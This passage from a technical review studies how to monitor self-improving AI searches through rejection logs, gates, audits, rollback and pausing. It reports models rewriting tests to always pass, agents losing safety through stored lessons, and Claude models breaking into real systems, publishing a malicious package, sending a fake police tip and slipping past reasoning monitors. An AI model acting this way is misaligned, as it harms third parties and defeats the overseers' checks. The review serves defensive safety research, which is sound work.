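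EvoReplay, the software that Pelleriti and colleagues released with EvoTrace, can already rerun a saved context with the original model or a different one. They used it to test whether a search could reproduce its breakthroughs, not to look for drift. In one case, only half of the replayed programs passed evaluation, so a single replay per context would be unreliable.

Replay is harder to interpret when a language model learns from a growing history in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The analyst has to keep the old task and incumbent but replace the early history with the current one, which may refer to code written later.

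Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents stored lessons from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. On a set of web tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without stored lessons and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%. Most of the rise therefore came from the content of the lessons rather than the length of the prompt.

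### Evidence from self-evolving agents

Repeated selection could cause drift even if no proposal is obviously harmful. In the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a possible mechanism. A gate that selects updates for usefulness may keep some that are safe only in the situation where they arose, and the agent then builds later candidates on them. The survey calls for studies that follow agents through many updates.

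In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four agent components that can change. They use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results.

- **Model:** A language model trained on problems it had generated itself for 200 steps. Tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline in safety.
- **Memory:** A coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.
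- **Tools:** Agents created tools for harmless tasks and then reused them where security mattered. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases.
- **Workflow:** An automated search spent 20 iterations improving the sequence of steps an agent used for programming. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

The workflow experiment is the closest to the searches discussed so far. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous. Shao and colleagues tested the initial and final workflows but not the rejected ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether proposals became steadily less safe or the search happened to select one bad design. The tool experiment had no earlier version for comparison, so it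 is better evidence of unsafe tools than of drift.

Safety can also decline suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behavior was stable until round 60 and then became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was a single run with ten test queries at each check, so the exact timing is uncertain. Still, a monitor that looks only for gradual trends could respond too slowly to such a change.

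In other experiments, most of the decline in safety came early. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on household tasks after every 20 steps of learning, and the share of harmful requests the models carried out rose quickly and stayed high. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three models for 500 steps on self-generated problems. Refusal rates for harmful requests began at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at about 70–75%. A baseline taken early in such a run would already include much of the change, so it is safer to sample the proposer before the search begins.

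An agent may behave harmfully more often because it has become better at completing tasks, including harmful ones, rather than more willing to cause harm. Zhao and colleagues examined household tasks in which stored lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the response changed mainly because the lessons had corrected the format of the agent's output.

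*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also reports that initially aligned agents became less aligned as they learned from experience, and that unwanted strategies could spread from one agent to another. Together, these studies are good evidence that improvement on ordinary tasks can erode safety. They are weaker evidence about rejected proposals, because the researchers tested agents whose changes had already taken effect.

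### Hack attempts during reinforcement learning

Some reinforcement learning studies come closer to observing proposals because they record a model's attempts during training, including those that receive no reward. However, these attempts are individual outputs, not complete policy updates that a gate has rejected.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that tested their code. The prompts never suggested doing so. The researchers labelled all the outputs, 256 per training step, and found the same three phases in both models:

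1. In roughly the first ten steps, many outputs rewrote the test function, but most of them failed because the model's solution did not pass its own tests.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, rewriting became less common and the models tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, rewriting returned. The models now replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this soon dominated training.

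The pattern appeared with all five random seeds. A monitor that counted only successful hacks would have missed most of the early attempts. But some of those attempts may have been harmless, because a model honestly writing tests for its own faulty code would also rewrite the function and fail.

Wu and Tang also investigated why the rewriting returned. They limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, and lower limits made successful hacking begin sooner. With easier problems, only one of the two models returned to rewriting. This supports the idea that a search is more likely to produce exploits when legitimate gains are scarce.

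In a similar setup, Deng and colleagues defined a hack attempt more broadly, counting any test function that accepted a placeholder program, rejected a correct solution or was strictly weaker than the official tests, even if the model's code failed. This definition includes unsuccessful attempts, but it could also include tests that cover too few cases by mistake.

One study covered 325 training runs with more than 19.3 million outputs. A run's *onset* was the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. A higher hack rate before training did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset, and repeated runs with identical settings also differed. A low violation rate in the baseline period therefore offers limited reassurance. Sampling more outputs per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because it gave the model more chances to produce a rare hack.

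*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a model could change either the puzzle or its test. When the researchers trained eight models directly, two learned to hack. They then trained the other models on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of these models later reached hack rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning. The researchers counted an output as a hack only if it passed the test without solving the puzzle. This excludes failed attempts, so the rates of nearly zero at the start of training could hide some unsuccessful tampering.

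| Study | What the researchers observed | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Agents before, during or after changes | Not tracked |
| Zhao and colleagues | Agents using stored lessons | Not tracked |
| Liu and colleagues | Saved versions of models in training | Not tracked |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Outputs during training | Not counted as hacks |
| Wu and Tang | Outputs during training | Counted |
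| Deng and colleagues | Outputs during training | Counted |
| Pelleriti and colleagues | Programs generated by searches | Included, but not labelled for safety |

None of these studies measured how safety violations changed among the rejected proposals of a search with a gate. It is reasonable to infer that such proposals would drift in a similar way, but this needs a direct test.

### Why violations may fall

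A violation rate may fall because the proposer has learned the rule, which is the desired result. It may also fall because the proposer has learned only what the checker detects, or because it has stopped trying the kinds of change that involve the rule. A growing penalty, such as a rising Lagrange multiplier, could lead to any of these results.

A decline can also be temporary. The one in the middle phase of Wu and Tang's experiment happened because one method of hacking had failed, not because the models had learned to leave the tests alone.

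An analyst can test whether a proposer has learned to get past the checker by applying a second check that has never influenced the search. Suppose the usual checker finds violations in 16% of early proposals and 4% of later ones, while careful human review finds 17% and 15%. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from violations the checker misses. Deng and colleagues warn that penalizing detected hacks can encourage a model to conceal them.

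Wu and Tang could measure hacking separately from the detector used in training, because rewriting the test function is easy to identify in code. In one experiment, they penalized outputs during training that another language model judged to be hacks. This lowered the final hack rate from 99.9% to 31.6% for one of their two models.

Violations can fall because the search explores less. If it stops editing the tests, for example, it will break fewer rules about them even if the proposer's tendencies haven't changed. Reporting both the number of test edits and the share that break a rule would reveal this. When there are too few recent test edits to calculate a rate, the analyst can replay earlier contexts that involved the tests and see whether the current proposer still breaks the rule.

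## Checking whether rejections predict harm

A cluster of violations or a rising violation rate is a useful warning only if it helps predict that the gate will later accept something unsafe. No published study appears to have tested this in an automated search. The closest is *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which gives coding agents tasks with obstacles and records what they do once they have enough evidence to stop. It counts unsafe requests, including those the system refuses, and records whether the finished patch passes its tests. Neither measure shows whether a gate later accepts something unsafe, because both describe how an agent reacts to an obstacle, and a patch can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

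More rejections don't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose one search makes 20 unsafe proposals and its strict gate rejects 19, while another makes 10 and its lax gate rejects 5. The first search has nearly four times as many rejections but accepts only one unsafe proposal, while the second accepts five.

### Designing a test

A sound test would follow many searches from start to finish:

1. **Fix the signal in advance.** It might be three or more violations of the same rule in the first 100 proposals. An analyst who tries 20 definitions and reports the best one has run a search too, and luck will inflate the result.
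2. **Audit what the gate accepts later.** The outcome might be that at least one proposal accepted after the first 100 turns out to be unsafe. The auditors should not see the rejection log, and they need checks that the gate doesn't use.
3. **Make a baseline forecast from accepted proposals alone.** It can use their size, their gains on the visible score and the files they changed. The analyst then adds the signal and compares the two forecasts on runs that played no part in building either.
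4. **Repeat the search many times with the same gate, in isolation, without acting on the signal.** If operators stop every run that raises an alarm, they may prevent the failures it predicted, and the signal will look useless.

The baseline is necessary because the rejected proposals may add no information beyond the accepted ones. A search that often proposes edits that weaken tests may also have several suspicious test edits among its accepted proposals, and an auditor could find those without the log.

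The recording scheme in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) would suit the audit. It logs the model's proposal, the gate's decision and the outcome separately. An independent process observes the outcome directly, because a command that the software reports as successful may not have had the intended effect. The audit should also cover the incumbent, because a search can cause harm without accepting anything new. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), an unsafe incumbent stayed active when the gate rejected every proposed replacement.

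Such a test needs far more runs than most studies have. If 30% of runs with the signal and 10% of runs without it later accept an unsafe proposal, a study needs about 62 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Showing that the signal improves on the baseline could take even more runs. AIDE² had only three runs, and only one of the four systems in EvoTrace recorded any rejections.

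### The missing outcomes of refused proposals

Even a successful test of this kind would not show how much harm the rejected proposals would have done, because they never took effect. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes that it arises because the data for evaluating a decision system come from the system that people want to improve. In bail decisions, a standard example, researchers can observe whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if a judge released that defendant (*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022).

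*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) among others, writes the problem as

*Y* = *ZY*\*.

In a search, *Y*\* is 1 if a proposal would cause harm once accepted and 0 if it wouldn't. *Z* is 1 if the gate accepts the proposal and 0 if it refuses. The log contains only *Y*, which is 0 for every refused proposal, whether or not it would have caused harm.

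The data alone therefore allow a very wide range of answers. Suppose an audit finds that one of the 12 accepted proposals in the invented log is harmful. If all 188 rejected proposals were harmless, the share of harmful proposals would be 1/200, or 0.5%. If all 188 were harmful, it would be 189/200, or 94.5%. Narrowing this range requires assumptions or new data.

One common assumption is that outcomes are *missing at random*. In the notation of *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring, this means

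P(*a* | *X*, *y*) = P(*a* | *X*),

where *a* is the decision to accept, *X* is the recorded information and *y* is the outcome. Among cases with the same recorded information, the decision then doesn't depend on the outcome. An automated gate satisfies this if the log stores everything the gate used. A human reviewer may not, because the reviewer can notice a danger that nobody writes down.

Automated gates often reject every proposal of the kinds that most concern a monitor. A gate that refuses every proposal that deletes a test, for example, leaves no accepted ones to count. If it accepted one in ten, an analyst could count each accepted proposal ten times to represent them all. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections require every case to have some chance of selection, and that this assumption is rarely reasonable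 under selective labels.

#### Reject inference

Lenders face the same difficulty, since they don't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. *Reject inference* means estimating those outcomes so that rejected applicants can be included when building a credit model. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, adapts a method that alternates between labelling rejected applicants and training the model. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes other approaches, including a model by the economist James Heckman that estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's default together. Some lenders can also buy information about how rejected applicants handled credit elsewhere.

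Labelling rejected cases is risky when they differ greatly from the accepted ones. A model trained on the 12 accepted edits in the invented log would have no example of a deleted test, so its prediction for one would be a guess, and training on that guess would only make the model more confident. *Fighting Sampling Bias* adds that selection distorts a model's evaluation as well as its training. A harm detector could perform well on accepted proposals and fail on the kinds that the gate rejects. Kozodoi's measure for comparing methods avoids artificial labels for rejected applicants, because using them would mean checking one set of guesses against another.

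Credit records bought from a bureau are the most useful precedent for a search because they contain real outcomes. A search has no equivalent source, but its operators can produce some of the missing outcomes themselves.

### Replays, planted violations and random audits

#### Isolated replay

Running a rejected proposal in isolation can reveal its harmful effects as well as its score. The result is less reliable when the proposal changes an agent, because the agent may behave differently in a test.

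*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations during real use. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations, so a replay could overstate the danger of a refused change. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct or incorrect purpose of the evaluation changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A replay should therefore keep the original instructions and add no hint about what the investigator suspects.

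Anthropic encountered a similar limit in September 2026 when it assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is uncertain evidence of what they would do on a real network.

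Replays also need to be repeated, because a single replay could end harmlessly by luck. In another of the incidents, a research model stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and in most of the new runs the model continued the attack.

#### Planted violations

Investigators can also submit proposals they know are unsafe and count how many the gate refuses. If it refuses 45 of 50, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. The planted proposals and their results must stay out of the proposer's history, or the search will learn from them what the gate refuses.

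A test with planted violations measures performance only on the kinds someone thought to plant. Before the incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

#### Random audits

A fair audit must include runs that raised no alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 runs raise one, and auditors find an unsafe accepted proposal in six of them. If they stop there, the signal appears to have caught every failure. Suppose they also check 16 of the other 80 runs, chosen at random, and find failures in two. Each sampled run represents five, so about ten of the 80 probably contain a failure. That means the signal caught only about six of 16 failing runs, or 38%. This estimate is rough because the random sample contained only two failures, but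 it is much better than the 100% from checking only runs that raised an alarm.

The cleanest way to get the missing outcomes would be to accept some cases at random. In credit scoring, this means approving some applicants regardless of their scores. A search could similarly pick a few proposals at random from those rejected for using slightly too much memory and run them in an isolated copy of the system. It should not do this with proposals that could cause serious damage.

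### Why most alarms can be false

A signal can predict harm and still be wrong most of the time if harm is rare. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2.4% of methods involved cheating attempts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad proposals, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and examines 10,000 proposals with the same rate:

| Proposals | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 216 | 24 | 240 |
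| Good | 488 | 9,272 | 9,760 |
| All | 704 | 9,296 | 10,000 |

Only 216 of the 704 alarms (31%) are correct, so an alarm alone is not proof of misconduct. The detector is still useful because about one in three flagged proposals is bad, compared with about one in 42 proposals picked at random.

The 2.4% rate is for attempts, and harmful acceptances are presumably rarer. If harmful acceptances made up 0.1% of proposals, fewer than 2% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

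Rates of about 2% also occur in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overstatements of success in around 2% of them and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. If a detector with the same accuracy looked for only one of these behaviors, about 27% of its alarms would be correct.

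Reducing false alarms often helps more than catching a few extra violations. In the table, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would make 33% of alarms correct, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 2.2% would make about half of them correct. Applying a second detector with the same accuracy as the original only to flagged proposals would raise the share of correct alarms to 89% if the two detectors' errors were independent, though the pair would catch 81% of bad proposals instead of 90%. But two language models given the same misleading explanation probably won't make independent errors.

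The events were much rarer in Anthropic's search for further incidents. A simple scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar severity. A reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 460,000 of the 9.2 million.

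### What zero violations can rule out

A log with no violations is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each of *n* independent proposals has a probability *p* of breaking a rule, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 1,000 proposals with no violations, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would produce about 30 violations in the next 10,000 proposals.

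Dependence between proposals weakens the evidence further. In the trading searches that Gençay studied, about 100 trials amounted to six to eight independent ones. If proposals in a code search were as dependent, 1,000 of them would count as 60 to 80 independent ones, and the upper limit would be roughly 4% to 5%.

The rule also assumes that the checker finds every violation. If it misses 10%, the limit for 1,000 independent proposals rises from 0.30% to 0.33%. A kind of violation that the checker always misses could occur at any rate. Accepted proposals provide even less reassurance because there are few of them. If an audit found nothing wrong with any of the 12 in the invented log, the failure rate among such proposals could still be as high as 22%.

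### Evidence from near misses

Workplace safety researchers have long debated whether minor events predict serious ones. In the early 1930s, the American insurance analyst H. W. Heinrich proposed that for each major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care, notes that people call this ratio a law although it was only an estimate. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* defines the ratio differently, with 300 near misses for each minor accident, which would mean 8,700 for each major one.

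More than 30 years after Heinrich, Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents and found a different ratio, 600 near misses for each serious injury. Neither ratio shows that preventing 300 or 600 near misses would prevent a serious injury. It might if near misses and serious injuries had the same causes, but a ratio of totals can't establish that.

Counts of near misses also depend on who reports them. In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, 1,551 of 2,200 operating room nurses in China had seen at least one near miss in the previous year, but only 478 (31%) of the 1,551 had formally reported one. In *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, near misses made up 26.3% of staff reports and actual incidents 72.6%. This is the reverse of Heinrich's pyramid, and the researchers suggest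 that incidents may be easier to recognize and seem more important to report. A gate that automatically logs every refusal avoids much of this problem, though hidden retries can still distort the count.

*Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites studies in which near misses often preceded accidents, and others in which acting on reports reduced serious accidents. The evidence about acting on reports is more useful because, when most nurses see a near miss each year, near misses will precede almost any accident in an operating room, whether or not they are related to it.

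#### Shared causes

Near misses are most informative when the same events could have ended in an accident. According to *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace*, some researchers define a near miss as an accident sequence that something stopped, while others include any event that caused no harm. A proposal that would have disabled a security check fits the narrow definition if only the gate prevented it from taking effect. A proposal that crashed because of a typo usually fits only the broad one.

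Minor and serious accidents can also have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well. But the rate of injuries from falls is a weak guide to the risk of an explosion. Similarly, frequent proposals of oversized files are poor evidence that a search will later tamper with its tests.

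The aviation and nuclear power industries study smaller incidents, a practice that *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* traces to Heinrich. NASA collects confidential reports of hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. These reports are valuable for learning how things go wrong, but they are voluntary, so counting them can't establish how often a hazard occurs.

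The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a more quantitative approach, called *accident sequence precursor* analysis. The agency starts with a real event, such as the failure of a backup generator, and uses a model of the plant to estimate the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage. This avoids treating all near misses as equally serious.

An investigator could apply the same method to refused proposals. Suppose a rule check refuses an edit that would have disabled a security check. If the rule check had failed, the edit would still have faced a hidden test that misses 30% of such edits and a human reviewer who misses 20%. It would have had a 6% chance of getting past both if their errors are independent, and as much as a 20% chance if they tend to miss the same edits. The investigator can plant violations to measure these miss rates and how often both checks fail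 together. This estimates how close a single proposal came to taking effect, which a count of refusals can't do.

### Obstacles before Anthropic's incidents

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of real cases in which an obstacle may have led to a worse action. Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

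In *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report, Park Junghwan (2026) reports that models looked for other tools after theirs were restricted or unavailable, turned to a real form after a practice form would not open, searched for an access token when data cost money, and shortened web addresses that were too long. Anthropic calls most of this behavior *persistence*, meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as instructed.

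These cases support the idea that an obstacle can push an agent toward an unsafe alternative. They are weaker evidence about rejected proposals, because the obstacles were broken tools, fees and technical limits. None of the cases involved a model retrying an unsafe proposal in another form after a gate rejected it.

The report also can't show how well obstacles predict incidents, because it starts from the incidents. Suppose a model meets an obstacle in 400 of 1,000 runs, four of those 400 end in an incident, and none of the other 600 do. Every incident followed an obstacle, but only 1% of the runs with an obstacle ended in an incident. Anthropic often runs the same evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, as Park explains, so its records may contain the data needed to calculate the real percentage, including the number of runs in which a model met the same obstacle and stopped.

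In the incident with Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic assessed in September, a longer sequence of failed attempts preceded serious harm. The model was trying to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and needed an email address to register. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When these attempts failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

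Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed this incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led them to classify the run as causing no real harm. A count of failed payments and registrations would not depend on the model's explanations, so it might have made the problem detectable before the upload. To test that idea, researchers would need the same count for harmless runs of similar exercises, where failed attempts may be just as common.

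## Acting on the signal without losing it

The response to a warning in the rejection log should depend on how strong the evidence is. These responses run from the least disruptive to the most:

| Response | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Any alarm | Reviewers' time and alarm fatigue |
| Re-test | A surprising result that could be noise | More computing and a slower search |
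| Repair the rule or checker | The gate refuses harmless proposals or passes harmful ones | Old scores no longer apply |
| Narrow permissions | Repeated attempts to reach things the task doesn't need | Some useful work becomes impossible |
| Change the editing source | New proposals keep inheriting the same fault | Some earlier improvements are lost |
| Roll back | The incumbent fails a current check and another version passes | Later improvements are lost |
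| Pause | No version passes, or nobody trusts the checker | Work stops |

If the incumbent may already be causing harm, operators should roll back or pause first and investigate afterwards.

### Inspecting and re-testing

Inspection means reading the proposal, its context and the result of each check. Much of this work is wasted when most alarms are false. The detector in the earlier example raised 704 alarms, of which 216 were correct. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 117 hours to read them all, and someone who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss real problems. Grouping near-copies before review reduces the number of proposals to read.

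Reading a record is also an unreliable way to find the cause of a failure. In a test for *VERSE*, researchers planted a faulty step in an agent's work, and a language model reading the record named that step or a neighbouring one only 57.3% of the time. VERSE therefore reruns the recorded failure to see whether it recurs, then changes the suspected step and runs the rest again. If the failure disappears, that step probably contributed to it.

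Re-testing also shows how much of a gain was luck. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent reran its best prompt on a set of questions and scored 4.2 points lower. It then decided to trust only consistent gains of three to five points.

Searches that used VERSE's tools took 1.3 to 2.5 times as long as those without them, though the extra tests caused only part of the delay. The tools caught many bad ideas early: in 112 of 170 tests, the draft fixed none of the tasks it was tested on. An optimizer can drop such a draft before it reaches the gate, so the rejection log should include these tests.

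### Repairing the rule or checker

Sometimes the proposer is responding sensibly to a faulty checker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a prompt optimizer that deleted correct compliance rules because a reference answer was wrong. Until someone corrects that answer, the gate will keep favouring the wrong proposals.

A repair also makes the stored scores outdated. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* measured how much damage old scores can do. Its researchers had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that must check permission before acting, usually to make them run more efficiently. The original programs were all correct. They recorded each program's actions independently of the program, so the record would include any unauthorized ones.

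One common shortcut was to save a permission decision and reuse it until the permission's version number changed. After eight edits, the researchers changed the rules. In one version of the task, revoking a permission now also cancelled those below it in the chain, without changing their version numbers. Programs that used the shortcut kept acting on the cancelled permissions.

The researchers followed 48 search histories through this change. When the search ranked programs by their old scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of them, although each of those archives held a correct alternative. In one history, a program from the third edit stayed in first place until the hundredth. Its old score was 0.108, but its current score was zero. The archive had held a correct program since the ninth edit.

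Refreshing the scores removed all 22 failures on the original tests. On independent tests with new combinations of events, three of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores. Refreshing scores can't reveal a fault that the tests don't cover. For example, one of the three programs saved separate decisions for different requests but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated that number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current.

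The choice of which programs get the new tests also matters. In a related set of 72 histories, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left all 22 unsafe final programs in use. Retesting programs before putting them into use removed all 22 on the original tests, but required 23% more testing.

### Narrowing permissions

When a proposer repeatedly tries to access something it doesn't need, removing the access is more reliable than asking it to stop. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, blocks internet access and runs the grader in a separate container so that the agents can't alter the grader.

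Blocking an action doesn't repair the program that attempts it. In one experiment from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, a guard stopped unauthorized actions as the programs ran. None of the 288 final programs caused an unauthorized effect, but 35 were still incorrect, for example because they failed to do permitted work. The guard should log each blocked action so that the evidence of a problem isn't lost.

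### Changing the editing source

The editing source is the version that the proposer revises, and it doesn't have to be the version in use. If new proposals keep repeating a fault in the version in use, the proposer can start from an older one.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* tested this on 42 programs that had become unsafe. Three language models had six rounds to repair them, with the same information about the failures. At the end, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty program, compared with one when they edited the original program.

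Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder. Two stronger models repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point, so changing the starting point helps most when the proposer struggles to remove a fault.

Editing the original program instead of the latest version loses earlier improvements. In longer searches that began with correct programs, editing the original cut running costs by 47.9%, while editing the latest version cut them by 60.9%. But 193 of the 288 programs from the latest-version searches were fully correct, compared with 269 from the searches that edited the original, so some of the larger saving came from skipping necessary work.

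### Rolling back

#### When every proposal fails

If a gate rejects every proposal in a round, the usual response is to keep the incumbent. This is sensible when the proposals only scored lower, since a good incumbent is hard to beat, but riskier when they all failed a safety test. Proposals usually copy most of the incumbent's code, so they may have inherited the fault that made them fail.

Suppose 5% of incumbents have a serious fault. Every proposal in a round fails 60% of the time if the incumbent is faulty and 10% of the time if it is sound. After a fully rejected round, the probability of a faulty incumbent is

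(0.05 × 0.60)/(0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 24%.

This is nearly five times the starting probability, and enough reason to run the current tests on the incumbent immediately.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* examined rounds in which the incumbent was already known to be unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for each of the 42 failed programs. In 14 of these 84 attempts, both repairs failed. In those 14 cases, falling back to the original program always restored safety, and keeping the incumbent never did.

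Those two results follow from the setup, because keeping a faulty program can't fix it and the original was correct by design. The more informative finding is that, even with strong models, one attempt in six produced no acceptable new proposal.

The problem can also persist. Across 198 other searches, the researchers found 346 rounds in which the tests rejected an unsafe incumbent and both proposals, but the incumbent stayed in use. All but one of these rounds involved Qwen3 Coder. A monitor that ignored rounds with no accepted changes would have missed all 346.

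An older version is not always safe. In 20 of the 72 histories, the latest program that had passed the old tests was unsafe after the rule change. The researchers therefore also tried *validated rollback*, which returns only to a version that passes the current tests. All 288 of its final programs were correct, and they cost 43.5% less to run than the originals.

That saving doesn't include the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost was about 35% lower than for the original programs.

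#### When the search becomes unstable

Rolling back can also help when a search keeps overcorrecting. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*. Their system rewrote prompts that detect symptoms in clinical notes, using 200 notes for development and another 200 for validation.

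Brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, appeared in only 3% of notes. Attempts to reduce false alarms made the system miss real cases, and attempts to recover those cases caused new problems. Over seven iterations, the share of cases it found on the validation notes swung between 0% and 100%. Even when the system found none, its accuracy was at least 95%, because nearly all the notes were negative.

The researchers tried two remedies. A guiding agent stepped in whenever the results stopped improving and told the system to try another direction. A selector let all seven iterations finish, then chose the one with the best development score. The table gives validation F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct:

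| Symptom | Last iteration, no remedy | Best result with guiding agent | Iteration chosen by selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The guiding agent reduced the swings on the development notes but made overfitting worse. For brain fog, it reached 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the validation notes. The selector chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, but the second would have been a better choice for brain fog, with a score of 0.44.

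The argument against intervening rests mostly on brain fog, which accounts for only about six cases (3% of 200 notes). The research group's own summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), draws the broader lesson that one should let the process run and then pick the best outcome. That is reasonable only if no version takes effect before the search ends.

Giving an agent better information may help when redirecting it doesn't. In *SelfOp* (2026), a self-improving security agent peaked at 50% on its validation tasks at step 6, then fell to the low 40s as it filled its instructions with duplicates. Returning to step 6 would have limited the loss. But when the researchers labelled each suggested change as new or already covered, the agent kept improving and reached 62.5% at step 11.

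### Pausing

Rolling back is impossible if no earlier version passes. In another experiment in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, a new rule invalidated every stored program in 24 histories, including the originals. The language model produced a valid repair in the first round in 23 histories and in the second round in the remaining one. Pausing therefore lost one round of work in that history, whereas keeping the incumbent meant running an unsafe program for that round.

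Pausing had little downside because these programs were small and the tests were correct. A long pause could itself cause harm if people depend on the system.

### How feedback changes the signal

After a rejection, the designers must decide how much to tell the proposer. Each option has a different use and cost:

| Feedback | Best use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasons | Crashes, formats and published limits | Can reveal gaps in the checker |
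| Accept or reject only | Hidden tests | Makes faults harder to diagnose |
| None | Final tests | The proposer repeats mistakes |
| A separate monitor with private verdicts | Signs of probing or exploits | People must review and act on its findings |

#### Benefits of explaining a rejection

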